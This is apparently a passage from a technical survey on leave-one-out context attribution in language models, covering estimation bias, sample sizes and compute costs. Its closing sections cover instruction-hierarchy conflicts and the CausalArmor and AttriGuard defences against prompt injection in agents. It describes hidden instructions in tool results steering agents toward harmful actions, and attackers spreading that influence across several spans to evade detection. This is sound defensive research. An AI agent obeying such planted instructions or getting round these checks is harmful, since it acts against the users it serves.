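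The position of the planted span needs to vary. When Zhang and colleagues planted three sentences with different passwords, the model consistently favoured the first, so a method that gives the third sentence a low score in that prompt is probably right.

Finding a password is also an easy test, because one sentence contains the whole answer and no other text repeats it. A method that passes may still fail on a decision that depends on several documents.

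### Models that return no probabilities

When an interface returns only text, the researcher has to estimate both distributions by sampling. For a decision with listed options, the researcher runs each context n times, counts how often each option appears, and computes the JSD from the two sets of frequencies.

A JSD computed from sampled frequencies is too high on average. Two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical frequencies, so their JSD is almost always above zero even though the true value is zero. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* describes the same problem for information measures in general.

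The size of the bias follows from a standard result. Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, write the JSD as the entropy of the average distribution M minus the mean of the entropies of P and Q. According to *minet*, a paper on software for inferring gene networks, an entropy estimated from m samples with K possible outcomes is too low by about (K − 1)/(2m) nats. If the two contexts have the same true distribution and n answers each:

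1. The estimated entropies of P and Q are each too low by (K − 1)/(2n).
2. The entropy of M rests on all 2n answers, so it is too low by only (K − 1)/(4n).
3. The JSD is therefore too high by (K − 1)/(2n) − (K − 1)/(4n) = (K − 1)/(4n) nats, or about 0.36 × (K − 1)/n bits.

| Answers per context | Bias with 2 options (bits) | Bias with 10 options (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
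| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.003 |

With 20 answers per context, a span with no influence scores 0.018 bits on average for a two-option decision, almost exactly Li and colleagues' cut-off. With ten options, it scores more than twice the receipt's score. The problem is worse for open-ended text, because the bias of the JSD for word frequencies shrinks more slowly than 1/n, as Shade and Altmann show. Grouping the answers into a few categories before counting keeps K small.

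A shuffle test estimates the bias from the data. The researcher pools the answers from both contexts, splits them at random into two groups of n, computes the JSD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The average of these shuffled JSDs is the bias to subtract from the real score, and the share that match or exceed the real score gives a p-value. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* reports that shuffle subtraction worked well on simulated data with enough samples, though it tended to overcorrect slightly. Shuffling accounts for sampling noise but not for the effect of shortening the prompt, so placebo spans are still needed.

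For answers that don't fall into categories, Rauba and colleagues compare meanings. They sample answers to the original prompt, convert each to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the answers are to one another. These similarities form their null distribution. They then replace one token with a close neighbour, sample again, and measure how similar the new answers are to the old ones. Their formula for the null includes each answer's comparison with itself. With 20 answers, one comparison in 20 is then a perfect match, which exaggerates the model's consistency, so it is better to leave out these self-comparisons.

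### How many answers to sample

Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* that ln(1/ε)/(d × ln 2) answers are enough to tell which of two known distributions produced them, where ε is the error rate and d is the JSD in bits. With ε = 0.05, this gives 65 answers for the receipt's score of 0.067 bits and 217 for a score of 0.02 bits.

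In practice the researcher knows neither distribution and has to sample from both contexts. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If p and q are the probabilities of "approve" with and without the receipt, p(1 − p) is 0.105, q(1 − q) is 0.235 and (p − q)² is 0.067, so n is 40 answers per context. Testing ten spans at a significance level of 0.005 each raises the multiplier from 7.85 to 13.3 and n to 68. Detecting a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 would take about 775 answers per context even without this correction.

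Detecting an effect takes far fewer answers than estimating its score precisely. With 40 answers per context, the estimated JSD for the receipt has a standard error of about 0.047 bits and a bias of about 0.009 bits. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 bits takes nearly 900 answers per context. Even then, the standard error is almost as large as the 0.012-bit gap between the receipt and the rule, so the estimates could easily rank them in the wrong order.

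A span may still matter even when the samples show no significant difference. If the assistant approves 88% of the time in both samples of 40, the true difference could be about 14 percentage points in either direction. Ferrara uses an equivalence test, which can show that an effect is smaller than a stated limit. If the shop considers changes under 5 points unimportant, it needs about 720 answers per context for an 80% chance of showing that the effect of a span with no true effect is within that limit.

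## Counting the forward passes and reducing them

Placebo spans, repeated samples and a second removal method all multiply the number of times a researcher must run the model. Whether they are practical depends on how much computation one set of scores takes and how much of it the researcher can avoid.

### The basic cost

A prompt with n spans needs n + 1 forward passes, one on the full prompt and one with each span removed. The passes differ in length, so the number of tokens is a better measure of computation than the number of passes. The computation in a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model.

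Suppose a prompt consists of 20 spans of equal length. Each ablated context is 95% as long as the full one, so the 20 ablated passes process 19 prompt-lengths of text. The pass over the full context adds one more, for a total of 20 prompt-lengths.

If a prompt doubles in length and the spans stay the same size, there are twice as many passes and each is about twice as long, so the model processes about four times as many tokens. The HotpotQA prompts in *AttriBoT* average 41 sentences and 1,249 tokens, so scoring every sentence in a typical one means processing about 50,000 tokens. The paper's QASPER prompts, which contain questions about scientific papers, average 38 paragraphs and 4,116 tokens, so scoring every paragraph means processing about 150,000 tokens. If the researcher scores a whole response, every pass also has to process that response.

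### Reusing the text before the span

Much of this work is repeated. In the language models discussed here, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so removing span 12 leaves those of spans 1 to 11 unchanged. The researcher can therefore cache the keys and values during the first pass and start each ablated pass just after the cut. The keys and values after the cut need recomputing because the cached ones contain information from the removed span.

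With caching, removing the first span of the 20-span prompt means reprocessing the other 19, removing the second means reprocessing 18, and so on down to none for the last. The total extra work is 190 spans, or 9.5 prompt-lengths, compared with 19 without caching. Caching doesn't reduce the work of the first pass.

The saving depends on where the spans are. Scoring only the latest tool result requires reprocessing little more than the text after it, while scoring the operator's first instruction requires reprocessing almost the whole prompt. If the question comes after all the spans, every pass must reprocess it in full. Moving the question to the front would save computation, but it would change the prompt, and the researcher wants to explain the model's decision on the original.

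Caching should leave the scores unchanged, apart from rounding. In *AttriBoT*, Liu and colleagues found only small differences. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times, compared with 2 in theory.

### Batching

A graphics chip can process several inputs at once, so running all 20 ablated contexts as one batch may take little longer than running one, if the chip has enough memory and spare capacity. Batching doesn't reduce the total computation, because the chip still has to process every token.

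Batching can undo the saving from caching. If the software pads every input to the length of the longest, a single batch of 20 again processes 19 prompt-lengths, because the longest remaining text is 19 spans. Splitting the spans into four batches of five neighbours reduces the padded total to 11.5 prompt-lengths, close to the minimum of 9.5. Padding needs an attention mask because unmasked padding can change a model's answers. Changing the batch size can also slightly change the logits.

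### AttriBoT: scoring large units first

Caching still leaves a cost that grows with the square of the prompt's length. AttriBoT combines it with two approximations, and one of them is to score large units before small ones:

1. Remove each paragraph in turn and score it.
2. Keep the highest-scoring paragraphs and discard the rest.
3. Join the remaining paragraphs into a shorter context, then remove and score each of their sentences.

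In a document of ten paragraphs with ten sentences each, scoring every sentence directly takes 100 passes over 99 sentences, or 9,900 sentence-lengths. Scoring the paragraphs first takes ten passes over 90 sentences, or 900 sentence-lengths. If the researcher then keeps the two highest-scoring paragraphs, the second stage takes 20 sentence-lengths for a pass over the shortened context and 380 for the 20 ablated passes, for a total of 1,300.

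This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA. That is strong evidence for question answering, where a few sentences usually contain the answer, but weaker evidence for decisions with competing considerations. A paragraph with one sentence for approval and another against it can score near zero, and the method then discards both sentences. The correlation is also for log-probability drops. JSDs add up less reliably because they can't be negative or exceed 1 bit.

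Discarding paragraphs also changes the context in which the remaining text is scored. If a discarded paragraph repeated the refund rule, the other copy will score higher in the shortened context than in the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, MExGen, that keeps the less important text in place and divides only the most important units into smaller ones, from paragraphs down to single words. In the ten-paragraph example, scoring the 20 sentences against the full document would require processing 2,880 sentence-lengths instead of 1,300, but their scores would be exact. MExGen also works with models that return only text, by measuring how similar the new output is to the original.

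### AttriBoT: using a smaller model

The other approximation is to compute the scores with a proxy, a smaller model that stands in for the model under study (the target). The target writes the response, and the researcher measures the probability the proxy assigns to that response with and without each span in the prompt. The proxy's probabilities only have to rise and fall with the target's, even if the proxy couldn't have written the response itself.

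Liu and colleagues compared the sentence scores of Llama 3.1 70B with those of smaller Llama models on HotpotQA. The correlation was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. It is safer to use the small model only to choose candidate sentences, then rescore those with the large model in a shortened context. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept ten sentences per prompt, they included 85% of the sentences that most influenced the large model's output. Rescoring can't recover the other 15%, because the large model never scores them.

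This table gives the theoretical computation for the 100-sentence document. One unit is the computation the 70-billion-parameter model needs to process one sentence. The table leaves out that model's first pass over the full context.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Exact scores | 9,900 |
| Exact scores with caching | 4,950 |
| Paragraphs first, then the sentences of the best two | 1,300 |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy, then the target on the best ten sentences | 1,240 |
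| 8-billion-parameter proxy alone | 1,140 |
| 1-billion-parameter proxy alone | 140 |
| 1-billion-parameter proxy, paragraphs first | 20 |

The method in the last row takes about 500 times less compute than exact scoring, even without caching. Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of more than 300 times, which made scoring a response about 30 times faster than generating it.

The AttriBoT paper measured faithfulness by whether the fast method found the same important sentences as exact leave-one-out scoring with the target model. It first used a statistical outlier test to pick out the sentences with unusually high exact scores. It then ranked all the sentences by the fast method and computed the average precision, which is 1 if the important sentences come first. If there are two important sentences and the fast method ranks them first and third, the average precision is 0.83, the mean of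 1/1 and 2/3. AttriBoT matched ContextCite's average precision with a small fraction of the compute.

The measure ignores the order of the remaining sentences and the size of the scores, so it doesn't show that a cut-off or a placebo test would give the same result with the fast method. It also treats exact leave-one-out scores as the truth, so if the prompt states a rule twice, a method counts as fully correct when it gives both copies a score of zero.

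### When a proxy misleads

Smaller proxies were less faithful in AttriBoT's tests. A proxy from a different model family, Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, was also less faithful, though the method still worked.

A proxy is most likely to mislead when the two models learned different things in training. Suppose the large model learned the refund law that applies to the shop and the small one didn't. Deleting the paragraph about that law would barely change the large model's answer but could greatly change the small model's, so the proxy might overstate the paragraph's influence. A small model might also follow an instruction hidden in an email when the large model would not.

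Differences in confidence between models also matter, especially for the JSD, because the same drop in margin gives a much lower score in a model that is nearly certain of its answer. The change in margin is therefore safer to take from a proxy.

A proxy that agrees more often with the target's decisions does not always give better influence scores. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tested this for software agents with five model configurations. It measured how often each proxy chose the same tool and arguments as the acting model, and how well the proxy's scores identified the sources that outside annotators had marked. Attribution quality did not rise steadily with agreement for either leave-one-out or the paper's own method. With the paper's method, two small Granite models ranked the marked sources higher than Qwen3.5-9B did when it scored its own actions,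 although they agreed with its actions much less often.

This is encouraging for people who study closed models, since a proxy may be their only way to get probabilities. But the annotators marked the sources that justified an action, which may differ from the ones that influenced the acting model, so a proxy can be good at finding relevant evidence and still be wrong about what the target used. The only direct check is to compare the proxy's scores with the target's on a sample of prompts.

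### Choosing the next run with a bandit

Another way to save computation is to run the model on fewer contexts and choose each one carefully. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, treat this as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. Their method, CAMAB, starts with a rough guess of each span's weight and how uncertain that guess is. In each round it does the following:

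1. Draw a plausible weight for every span, with more variation for the uncertain ones.
2. Run the model on a context with only the spans whose drawn weight is positive.
3. Record the average log-probability of the original response's tokens.
4. Update the weights and their uncertainty.

ContextCite chooses its subsets at random, so it uses as many runs on unpromising spans as on promising ones. Pan and colleagues compared it with CAMAB and a method based on Shapley values, using 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 40 runs per example on HotpotQA, removing CAMAB's top span from the context lowered the log-probability of Llama-3.1-8B's response by 0.521 on average, compared with 0.475 for the Shapley method and 0.429 for ContextCite. On news summaries, CAMAB and the Shapley method performed almost equally. They report that CAMAB needs up to 30% fewer runs for the same quality.

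This comparison does not include exact leave-one-out. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues checked the top span against human labels on 200 HotpotQA examples with at most 40 spans each. CAMAB's top span was a labelled fact in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for the Shapley method. CAMAB used 40 runs, and leave-one-out would have needed at most 41. Bandit search saves runs only if the prompt has many more than 40 spans.

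CAMAB chooses each subset based on the previous result, so one example's subsets can't run as a batch. Like ContextCite, it estimates an average weight over many subsets, which differs from the effect of deleting one span. Pan and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a poor solution, and that methods with broader sampling may do better when the budget is large.

### Sketching: a guaranteed error for every span

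None of these approximations comes with a guarantee that its error is small. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that has one. It assigns every span a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the span is fully present, and as the number rises the span's share of the attention shrinks, until at 1 no attention head attends to it. A leave-one-out value is the model's output with one span's number set to 1 and the others set to 0.

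The algorithm estimates these values with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by adding terms of increasing order, using derivatives at the point where every dial is 0. One backward pass through the model gives the first-order terms for all spans. Computing all the higher-order terms directly would take far too much computation, because a prompt with 1,000 spans has a million second-order terms, one for every ordered pair.

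A sketch avoids this by combining the terms at random. Suppose there are two spans, the first span's own second-order term is a, and the term for the pair is b. The researcher gives each span a random sign, +1 or −1, takes the derivative in that direction, and multiplies the result by the first span's sign. This gives a + b when the signs match and a − b when they differ, so the average over many random draws approaches a. The same computation also gives an estimate for every other span. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs so that the method works at every order. They compute exact values for the few spans with the largest expected errors.

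The algorithm needs a number of calls proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε to estimate all the values with an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability. This number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many calls. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than a forward pass because it includes the derivatives.

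The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. For each order r, stability requires the square root of the sum of the squared terms to be at most α/Bʳ for any chosen B, where α can depend on B but not on the length of the prompt. With B = 4, the limit falls fourfold with each order. Stability restricts how many spans can matter. If the squares of the first-order terms add up to at most 1, no more than 100 spans can have a first-order effect above 0.1, however long the prompt is. A decision that depends on a long list of small facts, or on complicated combinations of them, may break the assumption.

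So far, there is little evidence for stability in real models. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt with 12 paragraphs on Llama-3.2-1B, which answered a question about the colour of a heated coating. They computed an exact score for the paragraph containing the answer and sketched the other 11. The estimated size of the terms fell over the four orders they measured, as expected under stability. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that direct scoring may be faster for 12 spans.

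### Gradients and what they miss

Computing the first-order terms alone takes very little time. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues score every input token with one backward pass. In their example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069. A token's score is the largest change that a tiny adjustment to its input vector could cause in some property of the prediction. That property can be the logit of one word, the model's overall confidence, or, in the version they call Fisher Scope, the direction in which the whole distribution changes most easily.

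One test of the scores replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors. When Llama-3.2 1B had to predict the last word of a passage, removing Fisher Scope's top tokens lowered the log-probability of the correct word about five times as much as removing random tokens. Across six models and two tasks, the paper's methods matched or beat two established gradient methods. This shows that gradients can find important tokens, but the test did not compare the gradient scores with exact leave-one-out scores.

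Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient describes only small changes to the original input, while deletion is a large one. Consider an attention head that gives a span 99% of its attention and all the other text 1%. Turning the span's dial up by 0.01, toward removal, lowers its share by only about 0.0001. Extrapolating from the derivative to full removal gives a fall of 0.0099, but the share actually falls by 0.99. The estimate is a hundred times too small because the span is so dominant that weakening it slightly barely changes its share.

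A gradient can also overstate a token's influence, because the score is based on the worst possible adjustment to the token's vector, which may be nothing like deleting the token.

The gradient of the JSD at the full context is zero for every span, because the JSD between the full context and itself is zero, its minimum. A gradient method therefore has to differentiate something else, such as the margin.

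### Learning to predict the effect of a deletion

If the researcher plans to score many prompts with one model, training a predictor may save computation overall. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe one such predictor, AT2, in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. AT2 assigns a coefficient to each attention head. It scores a span by multiplying the attention the span's tokens receive from each head by that head's coefficient, then summing the results. To choose the coefficients, they ran 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 forward passes in total.

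Once its coefficients are trained, AT2 needs very little extra computation per prompt, because the model computes the attention weights anyway. Even when the software had to recompute them, AT2 was more than twice as fast as one forward pass. It performed about as well as fitting a separate regression to many deletions for each prompt, and it beat both a gradient method and a simple average over the attention heads. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as ones trained on the task itself.

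For prompts with 20 spans, 64,000 passes are enough to score 3,200 prompts directly, so AT2 makes sense only above roughly that number. The researcher must retrain it for each new model. It also learns from random subsets that leave out half the text, so, like ContextCite, it will assign some influence to duplicated text that leave-one-out scores at zero. AT2 may also do poorly on long prompts, since it was one of the seven methods that assigned most of the score to irrelevant text in the hidden-password test by Zhang and colleagues.

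A model can also learn to predict the results of its own ablations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether the model's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. The copy got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model of similar size trained on the same data about Qwen, and 8.9% for untrained Qwen. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had built the data so that about half the answers changed.

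This is good evidence that models can learn something about their own dependence on the input, but it saves little computation in this setting, because checking one hint directly takes one extra forward pass and is always correct. The method also predicts changes in the top answer rather than a divergence. The method could save more if one trained model could describe the influence of hundreds of spans at once, which the experiment didn't test.

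### Checking ARC-JSD's cost table

ARC-JSD uses plain leave-one-out without a proxy or a regression, and Li and colleagues report that it is up to three times faster than competing methods. The ContextCite entries in their compute table need correcting before anyone uses the table to choose a method. For a context of |C| sentences with T tokens each and a model with P parameters, the table correctly lists 2PT|C|² for ARC-JSD, which makes |C| passes over about |C| sentences. For ContextCite, it lists 2PT × 32² with 32 passes and 2PT × 256² with 256.

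Those squares can't be right, because each pass covers the whole context of |C| sentences, not 32 or 256 sentences. The compute for 32 passes should be 2PT × 32 × |C|, so the ratio of ContextCite's compute to ARC-JSD's is 32/|C| rather than (32/|C|)². This table compares the two ratios for the average context in each dataset. A value above 1 means that ContextCite takes more compute.

| Dataset | Sentences | 32 passes, as printed | 32 passes, corrected | 256 passes, as printed | 256 passes, corrected |
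|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 4.8 | 44 | 6.7 | 2,800 | 53 |
| HotpotQA | 51.1 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 25 | 5.0 |
| MuSiQue | 93.6 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 7.5 | 2.7 |

On MuSiQue, ContextCite with 256 passes takes about 2.7 times as much compute as ARC-JSD, which fits the claimed threefold speed-up much better than the printed formula does. With 32 passes, ContextCite takes about a third as much compute as ARC-JSD. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 32-pass version is more efficient for contexts of more than 32 sentences, but argue that it is less accurate.

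Even the corrected figures are rough. ContextCite's random subsets keep half the sentences on average, which halves its computation. Caching halves the computation for ARC-JSD but saves much less for ContextCite, because its subsets usually differ from one another within the first few sentences. With both adjustments, the ratio for 256 passes on MuSiQue is still about 2.8.

### A budget rule

Exact scores for n spans take n + 1 passes. To test some of them against noise, the researcher also needs placebos. If h is the number of spans to test at the 5% level with Holm's correction, a prompt needs at least 20h − 1 placebos, because the lowest possible p-value has to reach 0.05/h. The total is:

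passes per prompt = 1 + n + (20h − 1) = n + 20h

For prompts with 20 spans, the placebos soon cost more than the scores:

| Spans tested | Placebos | Passes per prompt | Passes for 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 40 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 59 | 80 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 399 | 420 | 210,000 |

Testing three spans instead of all 20 cuts the number of forward passes by four-fifths, but the researcher has to choose the three before looking at any scores. The rule applies only if the same placebos can be used for all the tested spans. If the spans differ greatly in length or position, each needs its own set, and three spans then take 198 passes. Caching roughly halves the computation if the spans and placebos are spread evenly through the prompt. Checking the results with a second removal method almost doubles the computation.

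For a model that returns only text, the researcher has to multiply the number of passes by the number of answers per context. With ten spans and the 68 answers per context that the receipt's effect required, one prompt needs 748 answers before any placebos.

With up to about 50 spans, exact scoring with caching is usually the best choice, because the alternatives save little compute and add errors of their own. With hundreds of spans, it makes sense to score paragraphs first and then the sentences in the highest-scoring ones, keeping the other paragraphs in the prompt if compute allows. A proxy, a gradient method or a trained predictor becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of prompts. Researchers who use one should also score perhaps 50 randomly chosen prompts exactly and report how often the faster method finds the same top span.

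## What studies using these scores have found

Three studies from 2026 computed leave-one-out scores and then used them to change a model's behaviour. This is a harder test of the scores than only reporting them, because a change based on the wrong span should be useless.

### Do system instructions outweigh user messages?

A company puts its rules for an assistant in the system prompt and expects them to take priority over what users write. In *IHDec*, Liu and colleagues tested whether the system prompt has more influence on the reply than the user's message. They used the rule-following part of IHEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether a reply obeys instructions about its format. In "aligned" prompts, the system and user messages agree. In "conflict" prompts, they contradict each other, and the model should obey the system prompt. For example, the system prompt asks for two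 paragraphs in capital letters and the user asks for one paragraph in lower case.

One study computed each role's Jensen-Shannon divergence at the first token of the reply, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for a Llama model trained with ISE, a method that labels every token with its role. In the ISE model, the system prompt had clearly more influence when the model obeyed it than when it didn't. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no such difference.

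In one-turn conversations, the system prompt usually had more influence than the user's message when the model obeyed. In longer conversations, the system prompt's average influence no longer exceeded the user's, even when the model obeyed. When the instructions conflicted, the user often had more influence overall, which Liu and colleagues call role-influence inversion.

The user's message usually comes last, so its influence could come from its position. To test this, researchers moved the system prompt to the end of the context, just before the reply. When the ordinary Llama disobeyed, the user's text still had more influence than the system prompt. The gap grew with longer conversations and with conflicting instructions. This is good evidence that position isn't the main explanation.

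The user's message contains the task. If a researcher removes "Write an essay about whales in lower case", the prompt no longer gives a topic, so the first token will probably change a lot, whichever message the model prioritizes. The system prompt in these tests mostly sets the format, so removing it changes the first token less. Removing a rule about the end of the reply, such as a required closing phrase, may not change the first token at all.

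When Liu and colleagues replaced the assistant's earlier replies with a neutral sentence, the ISE model obeyed the system prompt more often. It obeyed even more often when the replies were written as if the user had never contradicted the system prompt. Models tend to continue in the format they have already used, so some of the user's influence probably passes through the earlier replies, and the user's score may not include it.

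A fairer comparison would remove only the conflicting rule from the user's message and keep the task. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. They marked only the two conflicting instructions, usually 5 to 20 tokens each, and calculated how much each instruction contributed, through each attention head, to the logit of the first output token. This calculation needs only one forward pass, but it misses influence that travels through other tokens.

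In many attention heads, the user's instruction contributed more than the system's. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message barely changed which heads these were, so the user's advantage doesn't come only from the task.

### What happened when IHDec acted on the scores

IHDec is also the name of the method that Liu and colleagues built from these scores. For each token the model writes, it does the following:

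1. Compute each role's influence score. The method blocks attention to the role's text instead of deleting it.
2. For each role, list the lower-priority roles that have higher scores.
3. Take the log-probabilities of all tokens with those lower-priority roles removed, and subtract the log-probabilities with the higher-priority role removed. Tokens that the higher-priority text favours come out positive.
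4. Rescale this list to a fixed length and add it to the model's logits, with a weight that falls by 3% per token.

The starting weight is 1,300. If the adjustment were spread evenly over the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, it would move each logit by about 3.6 at the first generated token and half as much 23 tokens later. This is a strong push, and without the rescaling in step 4 the model often drifted into other languages. In multi-turn conflicts, 26.5% of its replies were not in English without rescaling, compared with 3.7% with it.

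This table shows percentage accuracy on the conflict prompts. The VerIH method trains a model to reason about which instruction takes priority.

| Model | Method | One turn | Several turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 15.1 | 31.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ISE | 26.8 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IHDec | 52.1 | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 27.7 | 25.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | VerIH | 47.6 | 51.7 | 49.7 |
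| Qwen3-8B | IHDec | 43.8 | 41.9 | 42.8 |

IHDec more than doubled Llama's accuracy and also raised its accuracy on aligned prompts from 66.0% to 71.0%. It did less well on Qwen3-8B, where VerIH beat it and accuracy on aligned prompts fell from 85.2% to 80.4%. Generating text with IHDec took about 1.6 to 2.1 times as long.

The table also complicates the paper's account of long conversations, because they don't always weaken the system prompt. The ISE model did much worse over several turns than over one, but the ordinary Llama did twice as well over several turns.

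Liu and colleagues tested what the scores contribute by comparing IHDec with two versions that ignore them when deciding whether to intervene. One always intervenes, and the other intervenes at random half the time. On Llama, the always-on version averaged 45.2% on conflict prompts and the random one about 31%. Most of IHDec's gain from 23.2% to 51.4% therefore comes from the intervention, and about 6 points come from using the scores to time it. The benefit of this timing was concentrated in conversations with several turns, where IHDec reached 50.7% and the always-on version 34.1%.

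The scores are poor at detecting conflict, though. They triggered the intervention in 55.5% of aligned one-turn prompts and 77.7% of aligned multi-turn prompts, compared with 86.3% to 98.5% of conflict prompts. Liu and colleagues say that aligned prompts also combine system rules with content-heavy user messages, which creates an imbalance between the scores. Their explanation fits the objection that the user's score mostly reflects the task. Liu and colleagues consider the side effects small compared with the gains. They describe the inversion as an association because they use the JSD as a diagnostic proxy and don't claim that it identifies causes.

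Zeng and colleagues' method amplifies the system's instruction and weakens the user's by editing cached values in the attention heads they identified. On a different set of conflicts, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 6.8% to 83.5%. But when they applied it to entire messages instead of the marked instructions, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. They expected some loss, because the user's message contains the question.

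Choosing the heads by their contributions also added little accuracy. Editing every head gave 83.9% accuracy, though it made the model repeat itself more often (in 0.29% of outputs, compared with 0.02%).

### Does an agent's action rest on the user's request?

*CausalArmor* (ICML 2026) is a defence for AI agents that uses leave-one-out scores to look for hidden instructions. If an agent sends an email because the user asked for it, removing the user's request should make the email much less likely. If a hidden instruction on a web page caused the email, removing the page should have a larger effect than removing the request.

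The defence runs only when the agent proposes an action with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or running a program. For the user's request and for each tool result, it computes:

score = [log P(action | full context) − log P(action | context without the span)] / number of tokens

If a tool result scores higher than the user's request, another model rewrites that result to remove instructions and keep the facts. The agent then decides again without seeing the reasoning it wrote after that result. A smaller proxy model, Gemma-3-12B, computes the scores.

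A signed log-probability drop suits this task better than the JSD, because the defence needs to find text that pushes the agent towards the proposed action and the JSD doesn't show the direction of a change. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bank's reply warns that the account is nearly empty. The agent pays with a probability of 0.6 with the warning and 0.99 without it. The warning's JSD is 0.21 bits, three times the receipt's score in the refund example, so a rule based on the JSD could treat it as suspicious. Its log-probability drop is −0.72 bits, which is negative because the warning made the payment less likely.

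The drop also works for actions that span many tokens, as it does for long responses. Dividing it by the number of tokens has no effect on the default rule, because that rule compares two spans' scores for the same action. The division matters only if the operator adds a safety margin, so that a tool result is cleaned even when it scores slightly below the user's request.

The signed drop also gives a bound on the risk. By its definition, the log-probability of any action equals its log-probability without the untrusted text plus that text's drop. The gap between the correct action and a harmful one therefore has two parts. Suppose that the agent prefers the correct action by at least β without the untrusted text, and that the cleaned text favours the correct action by at least a further γ. Each harmful action then has a probability of at most e^(−(β+γ)). Over T steps with k possible harmful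 actions, the chance of a successful attack is at most:

T × k × e^(−(β+γ))

With 10 steps, 5 harmful actions and β + γ = 8, the bound is about 1.7%. It assumes that the cleaning has worked. If the scores miss the malicious text, γ may not be positive.

### How well the defence worked

*CausalArmor* reports tests using three styles of attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack tasks for agents that handle banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. In this table, "attack success" gives the range across the three styles, and "usefulness" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with no attack.

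| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Usefulness, undefended | Usefulness, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% |

CausalArmor's security results are strong. The paper describes usefulness as close to that of an undefended agent, but it fell by 7.0 points for Claude-4-Sonnet and 6.2 for Gemini-3-Pro. PromptArmor, a defence that cleans every tool result, was about as secure but reduced usefulness to 74.2% and 77.3%. It also made ordinary tasks take about twice as long, while CausalArmor made them take 22% to 30% longer. Using the scores to skip unnecessary cleaning therefore preserved 8 to 9 points of usefulness on these two agents compared with PromptArmor.

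DoomArena, the second benchmark, is harder because its attacker is a language model that reads the conversation between a customer and a shop's agent and alters the shop's data in response. Attacks on Gemini-3-Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor, which reduced usefulness from 73.6% to 71.0%. A trained classifier let 5.6% of attacks succeed but reduced usefulness to 55.1%.

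The main weakness, as described earlier, is that an attacker could spread the influence over several tool results. The paper argues that spreading an instruction's influence evenly is hard in natural language, and that a successful attack usually has a "causal bottleneck", a decisive piece of text that turns the earlier preparation into an order. It suggests testing groups of spans in future work. The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The paper's example attacks each give the agent one complete instruction, so they don't test what happens when an attacker divides the influence on purpose.

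A tool result can also outweigh the user's request for a good reason. In one of the paper's cases, the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions. The notice announces a rent increase, so the correct action is to raise the scheduled payment. Because the notice supplies the amount, it may well influence that action more than the user's request does. Cases like this could explain some of the lost usefulness.

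*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that tests influence without using probabilities. It reruns the agent on versions of the tool results that keep the facts but weaken any commands, and blocks an action if the agent no longer proposes it. Benign actions tend to pass this test because the user's request already calls for them. The paper excludes cases where the user lets a document decide everything, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file", because an attacker who can edit the file only has to add an item, and no measure of influence can distinguish that item from the others.

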